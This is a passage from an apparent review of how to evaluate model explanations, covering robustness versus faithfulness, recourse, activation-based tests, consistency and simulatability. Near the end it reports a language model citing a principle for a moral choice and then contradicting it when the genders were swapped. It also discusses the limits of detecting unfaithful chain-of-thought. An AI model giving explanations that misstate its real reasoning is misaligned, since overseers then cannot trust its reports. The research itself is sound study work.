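where λ is the weight on robustness. For the larger of a and b at the same two inputs as before, λ = 0 gives the plain gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With λ = 1 the best explanations are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and with λ = 10 they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). Every step towards agreement is a step away from the gradient, unless the gradient is the same everywhere. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe the cost as an "explanation gap".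 ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and methods that smooth the heatmap in effect explain a surrogate model that doesn't.

Changing the model can avoid the choice between robust and faithful explanations. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gets robust explanations without a loss of faithfulness. Gradient explanations, however, can change abruptly even when the model's outputs are stable, as they do for a function that returns the larger of a and b. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, made gradient explanations both less sensitive and more faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also recommends such retraining to ease the tension. Retraining doesn't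 help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use, since it would produce a different model.

### Scores that disagree

Tests on real networks have found that some robust methods do badly on measures of faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues, who ranked methods by robustness with OSR, also measured fidelity. They replaced random sets of pixels with baseline values and computed the correlation between the drop in the logit and each set's total score. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether this reflects a trade-off but leave the question open.

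Part of the gap may come from a mismatch between the test and the method. For the model 3a + b at a = 0.1 and b = 1, setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 1. Gradient times input gives exactly these scores. The gradient gives (3, 1), which correctly describes the slope but ranks the features in the wrong order for this test. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the two kinds of score separately. However, gradient saliency has the same mismatch as SmoothGrad and still had higher fidelity, so the smoothing may also have reduced fidelity.

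For text, Yin and colleagues compared stability with comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's performance after someone deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest. They also added small, deliberately harmful noise to the vectors of those words and recorded how much it took to change the prediction. If the explanation has found the right words, a little noise should be enough. These are the results for BERT on the film reviews of SST-2:

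| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Noise needed (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| VaPGD times input | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.605 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.820 | 0.351 |
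| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

LIME did best on comprehensiveness but was among the worst methods on stability, while VaPGD led on stability but was far behind LIME on comprehensiveness. DeepLIFT and gradient times input did badly on both, so the two measures don't always conflict. Leaving out the random scores, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.2, so a method's stability is a poor guide to how it will do when words are deleted. The conflict also depends on the model. On a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, integrated gradients came within 0.003 of LIME on comprehensiveness and beat it by 0.2 on stability.

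Comprehensiveness is a disputed measure of faithfulness. As with deleted pixels, the model's performance may drop only because the altered text is unlike the training data. Deletion can also separate words that affect the prediction jointly. In one review, "not" and "hold" together made the sentiment negative, but by the deletion test "hold" mattered less than "will". If a model rates a review as positive despite the word "hate", deleting that word hardly hurts the prediction, so identifying it adds little to an explanation's score. For a model that analyses grammar, Yin and colleagues found that the output's similarity to the original was only about 0.8 after deletions, compared with 0.95 after adding small noise.

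Each test also favours methods that work the way it does. LIME and occlusion, which remove words, scored highest on comprehensiveness, and VaPGD, which shifts word vectors, needed the least noise. The table shows that measures of explanation quality disagree, but it can't show whether LIME or VaPGD describes BERT more accurately.

### Advice that has to jump

The conflict with robustness is provable when explanations are used for recourse, which means telling people who received an unfavourable decision what they could change to get a better one. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) requires only that, if some change within the person's reach would improve the output enough, the vector of attribution scores points in the direction of such a change. The vector's length doesn't matter, and if no such change exists, the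 scores may be anything.

They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both meet this demand and be continuous. Continuity is weaker than the Lipschitz conditions in most robustness criteria, because it rules out sudden jumps but lets an explanation change arbitrarily steeply. The proof holds for any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, except goals that are impossible or already met.

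Suppose someone wants to raise the output of the model f(x) = x² by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1 in either direction.

| Starting point | Gain from moving left by 1 | Gain from moving right by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The score must be negative at −0.3, where only a move to the left gains enough, and positive at 0.3, where only a move to the right does. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero gives no direction, even though at least one direction would work at every x. Any method that always gives useful advice must therefore be discontinuous.

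An output condition doesn't remove the conflict. Two inputs on opposite sides of the jump can be arbitrarily close, and so can their outputs, because x² is continuous. Some of these pairs fall within any tolerance above zero, so the test penalizes a method for the jump even though its advice was correct for both inputs.

SmoothGrad, by contrast, gives x² a score of 2x, which never jumps. At x = 0 the score is zero, so it recommends neither direction, although the person could have moved in either. The score still describes the slope exactly, so the theorem shows a conflict between robustness and useful advice, not between robustness and faithfulness in general.

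In another example from Fokkema and colleagues, a website accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness, and the model computes the square of that difference. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave all pixels the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all the same large positive score. Brightening or darkening the whole picture doesn't change the contrast, so none of these scores would help the user, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable.

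The theorem applies only to particular models. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, pointing to the nearest acceptable input is both useful and continuous. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few complex models do. For other models, an explanation could list every direction that works. For x², the list would contain only "left" at x = −0.26 and both "left" and "right" at x = −0.24, so these neighbouring inputs would at least share an option.

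### Is robustness still a guide?

Fokkema and colleagues put recourse before robustness, but they don't want explanations to change abruptly without need. They also mention the view that similar people should get similar options. For x², that view can be used to choose between equally correct answers. Both directions work between −0.25 and 0.25, so a method could send everyone in that range to the right. Neighbours would then get opposite advice at only one point, and everyone's advice would still be correct.

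Unstable explanations are also hard to generalise from, as the scores for words like "memorable" showed. Zhou and colleagues found that only 64 percent of the same sentiment classifier's scores for words such as "the" and "of" were between −0.05 and 0.05, though someone might expect the classifier to ignore such words. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which robust explanations helped people most with "what if" questions, while faithful ones helped most when people audited a model for compliance. Both findings support the view that robustness helps users, but by themselves they don't show that a robust explanation is more accurate.

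Yeh and colleagues link robustness to faithfulness more directly. They show that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. For example, if a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, a and b, lowering a by 0.5 reduces the output by 0.01 at (1.00, 0.99) and by nothing at (0.99, 1.00). The gradient, used as an explanation, predicts drops of 0.5 and 0. These predictions differ by 0.5, but the actual drops differ by only 0.01, so at least one prediction must be off by 0.245 or more.

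This argument holds only if the model responds to the same large change in nearly the same way at both inputs. In the decision tree that branches at b = 3, setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.7 on one side of the threshold and has no effect on the other. An explanation that changes across the threshold may therefore be right on both sides. Similar outputs at the two inputs don't guarantee similar responses to the change, so a tester would have to measure the responses too.

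In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that robustness should help to find faithful explanations. They want developers to use explanations to detect faulty reasoning behind correct outputs. They expect that, if robust explanations are generally faithful, different ones will agree on common themes. Hancox-Li similarly treats agreement between methods as evidence.

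Lee and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues as evidence that robustness is effective. But Yin and colleagues adopted stability as one of their definitions of faithfulness, so a high stability score can't be independent evidence of it. On the deletion test, which is separate from stability, Yin and colleagues' most stable method did much worse than LIME. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on how one measures faithfulness.

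One of their own examples shows another limit. Suppose that in the data used to train a translation model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Only a response to the profession would be a sign of bias. On inputs like the training data, both interpretations fit equally well and neither changes under small alterations, so a robustness test can't distinguish them. A sentence about a female doctor could, because the two interpretations predict different behaviour from the neuron in that case.

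Lee and colleagues therefore call reproducibility, in which they include robustness to perturbations, necessary but not sufficient. For explanations of single predictions, robustness is not even necessary, since the tree's correct explanation changes at the threshold. Requiring robustness makes more sense for claims about how a model works in general. If someone says that a classifier relies on feature a, and it switches to feature c after a tiny change in the input, the claim needs correcting, even if the explanation of each prediction was accurate.

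## Which tests can tell a faulty explanation from a real change in reasoning?

When similar inputs produce matching outputs but different explanations, the outputs alone can't show whether the difference comes from the attribution method or from the model. Researchers have therefore proposed examining the model's internals, testing explanations on models that are easier to check, and judging explanations by criteria other than stability.

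### Comparing activations

Agarwal and colleagues compare internal representations because earlier work had linked them to a model's behaviour. Their RRS score divides the change in the explanation by the change in the activations. If two inputs produce exactly the same activations in a layer that all the information passes through, the network's later steps are identical. Most pairs of inputs produce only similar activations, and the distance between activations is a poor measure of how much the reasoning differs.

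Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* how arbitrary that distance can be. They study linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute activations h = W₁x and an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the activations but not the output. In one example, they chose weights that solved the task perfectly while the activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant.

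The table shows how this affects RRS, using two networks that compute the model 3a + b. It lists each network's score for gradient times input when b rises from 1 to 1.1.

| Hidden units | Output | Activations at (1, 1) | Activations at (1, 1.1) | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 × first + second | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.1 | 1 |
| a and b − 0.9a | 3.9 × first + second | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.2 | 0.1 |

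The explanation changes from (3, 1) to (3, 1.1) in both networks. The second network's score is ten times as good only because one of its hidden units doubles.

Braun and colleagues compare different networks, but their analysis also shows how a single network's activations can change a lot while its output stays the same. The hidden layer may carry features that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them out.

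In language models, the effect of a change in activations depends on its starting point and direction. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved a model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. Within a stable region the output barely changed, but at the border a small step could change it greatly. The path between two prompts typically crossed only one border, although hundreds or thousands of the network's gates switched on or off along the way.

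*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that Gurnee replaced a model's activations with an imperfect reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of features. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random vector equally far from the original activations did. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that models absorb small changes to their activations but are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

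Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe basins that attract nearby activations. The model was more likely to switch to the intended language when they adjusted the strength of an intervention to carry activations from one basin to another than when they used a fixed strength.

Counting only changes that cross a border between stable regions would largely repeat the output condition, because the study of stable regions maps those borders by comparing the model's outputs. The test could still miss cases where the model reaches the same answer by different reasoning.

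*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers can often read a variable from a model's activations even though it plays no part in the behaviour. A better test of whether the model uses the variable is to swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes accordingly. Shi and colleagues did this with reworded questions, but their results for the middle layers were inconclusive.

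### Models with known reasoning

If the model is simple enough, a tester can check its reasoning directly. For example, reading the tree that branches at b = 3 shows that its reasoning changes there, so it is wrong for a robustness test to count the switch in occlusion's explanation as a fault.

Even when the model's reasoning is known, which scores are correct depends on what the explanation is meant to show. At (7, 3.01, 8), the tree tests b and c but never a, and occlusion scores a at zero. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 0.35 for a, −0.2 for b and 0.25 for c, so a ranks first even though the tree never tested it. The Shapley value for a also includes its effect when b is removed, which sends the input down the branch where a determines the output. This ranking is wrong if the explanation should retrace the tree's steps, but not if it should divide the output among the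 features.

Training can also plant a rule in a larger model. Yeh and colleagues trained an image classifier to rely on a caption, which gave them a correct answer to compare explanations with. Ju and colleagues used a two-part model that shows which words reached its classifier. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 85.6 percent, against 86.4 percent for the ordinary BERT classifier they trained for another experiment, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two models reason alike.

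Results from such models transfer to the model of interest only when their cause is also present there. Gradient saliency fails on the tree because the output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the failure is little evidence about a network whose output slopes everywhere. LIME's sampling noise comes from the method itself, so it will also occur with other models. Successes transfer less well, because a method that handles three features and two branches may fail when thousands of features interact.

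### Hardened models and confident predictions

Ju and colleagues hope to keep the model's reasoning steady by testing explanations on more robust models, such as adversarially trained ones, and by leaving out uncertain predictions.

If a method's explanations remain unstable on an adversarially trained model, the model is less likely to be the cause, and the method may have a fault that also affects its explanations of ordinary models. If the explanations are stable, we learn much less about ordinary models, because adversarial training may have removed the behaviour that the method describes badly.

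Adversarial training doesn't make activations easier to compare either. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, robustness to input noise did not constrain how the hidden layer represented the task. Robustness to weight noise did, but adversarial training targets changes to the input.

Filtering for high confidence is imperfect because a model can be confidently wrong about adversarial examples. Ju and colleagues suggest calibration techniques, which bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Even with perfect calibration, the filter would exclude many people who most need an explanation, such as a loan applicant whom the model narrowly rejected. The test could therefore miss a method's failures on their cases.

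### Should the explanation change with the prediction?

Different predictions usually indicate different reasoning, so a tester can also require explanations to change when the prediction does. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) requires a method to give similar explanations for similar pairs of input and output, and distinct explanations for distinct pairs. It allows exceptions to the second requirement, since the same explanation may sometimes be right for two different cases.

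Schuster and Boge argue that a method which meets only the first half could hide a model's weakness by giving an adversarial example the same explanation as the original. A method that meets only the second could exaggerate the model's sensitivity to trivial changes. The two halves exclude both the method that scores pixels by their distance from the centre and a method that assigns random scores. They don't exclude a method that scores pixels by brightness and reverses every sign when the predicted class changes, even though it uses only the label from the model. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness.

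Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, measure how much explanations change when an attack fools the model:

1. Search for a slightly altered text that gets a different label. One attack swaps words for similar ones, another changes characters within words, and a third changes details such as names, places and numbers.
2. Keep the altered text only if the model gives the new label a probability of at least 70 percent.
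3. Compare the word rankings before and after with τ, a version of Kendall's correlation that can handle texts with different words.
4. Convert the correlation to a distance, d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2, and average it over all pairs.

They tested six methods on two language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. The table shows the distances for BERT after word swaps, where higher is supposed to be better. It also shows comprehensiveness on SST-2 for comparison. Integrated gradients appears with and without multiplication by the input.

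| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) | Twitter (hate speech) | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, multiplied | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

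Manna and Sett conclude that gradient saliency and unmultiplied integrated gradients are not sensitive enough. They present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so the test is mainly useful for rejecting methods.

Even a rejection is doubtful because of how distance is calculated. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of zero and a distance of 0.5, so random scores would do better than gradient saliency on every dataset. Distances well above 0.5 mean the ranking was partly reversed, which can happen even when the model's reasoning has hardly changed.

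Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a contribution for each word and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. In one review, "funny" contributes 4.2, "slow" −2.0 and "long" −1.2, for a total of 1. If "amusing" replaces "funny" and contributes only 2.2, the total falls to −1 and the label changes to "negative". An explanation of the new label reverses the signs, giving −2.2 to "amusing", 2.0 to "slow" and 1.2 to "long". The ranking is now the exact reverse of the original, so d is 1, its maximum, even though the classifier still adds up word contributions in the same way. A method that reports only the size of each contribution would keep the same ranking, and d would be 0.

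This effect may account for part of the gap between gradient saliency, which is often reported without signs, and the methods at the top of the table. It would also fit the leading methods' lower scores on AG News, because with four classes the explanation of the new label is no longer the explanation of the old label with its signs reversed.

The attack on names, places and numbers adds little evidence. For BERT on SST-2, the paper reports an accuracy of 92.43 percent before the attack and 99.42 percent after it. An attack can't raise accuracy, so the second figure is probably the share of texts that kept their label. If so, LIME's distance of 0.86 under this attack comes from only a few reviews.

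### Same explanation, same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, start from the explanations instead. If two inputs get the same explanation, they should also get the same prediction. With e(x) for the explanation and f(x) for the predicted label, the consistency of an explanation at x is

P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

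where x′ comes from the data on which people will use the model. This test never penalises an explanation for changing, so a real change in reasoning can't count against the method. If the explanations match and the predictions differ, the explanation must have left out something that affected the prediction.

A related measure, sufficiency, applies to explanations that state a rule. If the explanation for labeling a picture "savannah" is that it contains a zebra, every other picture with a zebra should get that label too, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree.

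Gradient saliency fails the consistency test on a simple model that accepts an applicant when 3a + b is above 4, because the gradient is (3, 1) for everyone, accepted or rejected. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient describes a function only up to an added constant. LIME can also fail. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so identical scores mean identical outputs.

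SHAP therefore passes because of how its values add up, whether or not it divides the credit correctly among the features. A method that gave the first feature the entire sum and every other feature zero would also pass.

Consistency is also hard to measure, because the estimate counts an explanation as zero if it occurs only once in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an explanation that highlights every word. Its true consistency is 1, since the same words always get the same prediction, but the estimate was 0 because no two reviews were identical. They also prove that consistency sometimes can't be estimated from any finite sample, because two explanation methods can give the same explanations on every such sample while one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

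SHAP's scores rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers tried simplifying the scores before looking for matches. The table shows the estimates for classifiers built from many small decision trees.

| Version of the SHAP scores | Adult (incomes) | Covtype (forest types) | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| One decimal place | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Signs only | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
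| Order of features only | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The correct value for the exact scores is 1 in every column. Simplifying the scores produces more matches but loses the guarantee, because rounded scores no longer add up to the output. The result then depends mostly on the simplification.

Even when explanations repeat, the test needs a lot of data. Dasgupta and colleagues used each decision tree as its own explanation, so the true consistency was 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimated consistency reached 0.9 only after 4,300 examples.

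The most consistent explanation method can also depend on the population. In one experiment, records in the Adult data were randomly assigned to two groups, with lower-income records having a 75 percent chance of being in the first group and higher-income records a 25 percent chance. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a short list of conditions, had the highest consistency in the first group (0.934), while rounded SHAP scores had the highest in the second (0.885).

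### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation that captures how a model decides should help someone predict its answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers do this. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

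In one task, a model is given a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, is given the answer and a description of a second patient, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The second description comes from a real patient record that differs from the first in at most two features, because invented changes can produce medically implausible cases.

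The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, NSG is 10/30, or 33 percent. A negative value means that explanations mislead the predictor.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the average accuracy of the five predictors, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and average NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent across models. NSG was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0 percent, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8 percent. Early results also suggest that explanations help more when the model states higher confidence, which gives some support to Ju and colleagues' advice on low-confidence predictions.

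Perfect prediction is impossible if a model gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness limited NSG to 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma-3-27B. The models scored only 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so most of the shortfall from 100 percent has other causes.

Some explanations were misleading. For about 6 to 15 percent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

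A test that compares the wording of explanations could miss this failure. If the model had cited the same principle for both choices, its explanations would have looked stable. Such a test could also treat two explanations as different because they share hardly any words, even though both lead a reader to the same correct prediction. The predictive test avoids these errors by comparing the explanation with what the model does next.

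But an explanation can help predict a model's behavior without coming from the model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG for the original and replacement explanations, using the three best models of each family.

| Model family | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
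| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than the outside explanations in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the outside explanations came from models with no access to the first model's internal states, and they still achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit can therefore come from a sensible account of the question.

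An explanation can also describe one decision accurately and still do badly on the predictive test. At (7, 2.99, 8), occlusion correctly shows that the tree's output of 0.9 depends on a. Someone who relied on this explanation would expect 0.9 at b = 3.01 as well, but the output there is 0.6. This wrong prediction would count against the explanation, even though its cause is a real change in how the tree decides. The explanation "b is below 3 and a is above 5" would avoid the error because it includes the condition for the switch.

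### Where behavioural tests stop

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any test of behaviour can detect. The paper examines whether chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, describes how the model reached that answer. It defines a behavioural detector as a test that applies a fixed set of interventions, such as edits to the question or the written reasoning. The detector records the model's responses, R, and computes a score g(R) from them alone.

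The theorem concerns two mechanisms, one that uses the written reasoning and another that produces it only as a by-product. If both respond identically to every intervention in the set, every behavioural detector gives them the same score, because the detector's scoring function g receives the same responses R in both cases. A more powerful detector or more data from the same interventions therefore can't tell them apart.

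The condition is strict because the responses must match exactly, and the theorem doesn't show how often real mechanisms meet it. Mohammad and colleagues name two ways to distinguish mechanisms that meet it: a wider range of interventions, or information about the model's internal states.

Wider interventions help only if the mechanisms give different outputs for some input. Suppose one model always outputs 3a + b, and another outputs 3a + b unless a is above 100, in which case it outputs b. Tests with a between 0 and 10 can't separate them, but a single test at a = 101 and b = 1 can. By contrast, max(a, b) and (a + b + |a − b|)/2 are calculated differently but have the same output for every input. Occlusion and the Shapley value give both the same scores because these methods depend only on the outputs. To tell them apart, a tester has to look at the calculation itself.

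Access to a model's internals hasn't solved the problem in practice. Mohammad and colleagues built a detector that reads a language model's hidden states and tested it on a measure that gives higher scores when verdicts stay the same under harmless changes and shift under real ones. When each gave verdicts on 70 percent of cases, the detector scored 0.64 and a simple ensemble of detectors scored 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To train and check any such detector, researchers also need examples in which they already know whether the written reasoning is faithful. Mohammad and colleagues say researchers can approximate this by asking experts to judge the reasoning or by planting a cue that decides the answer but never appears in the reasoning.
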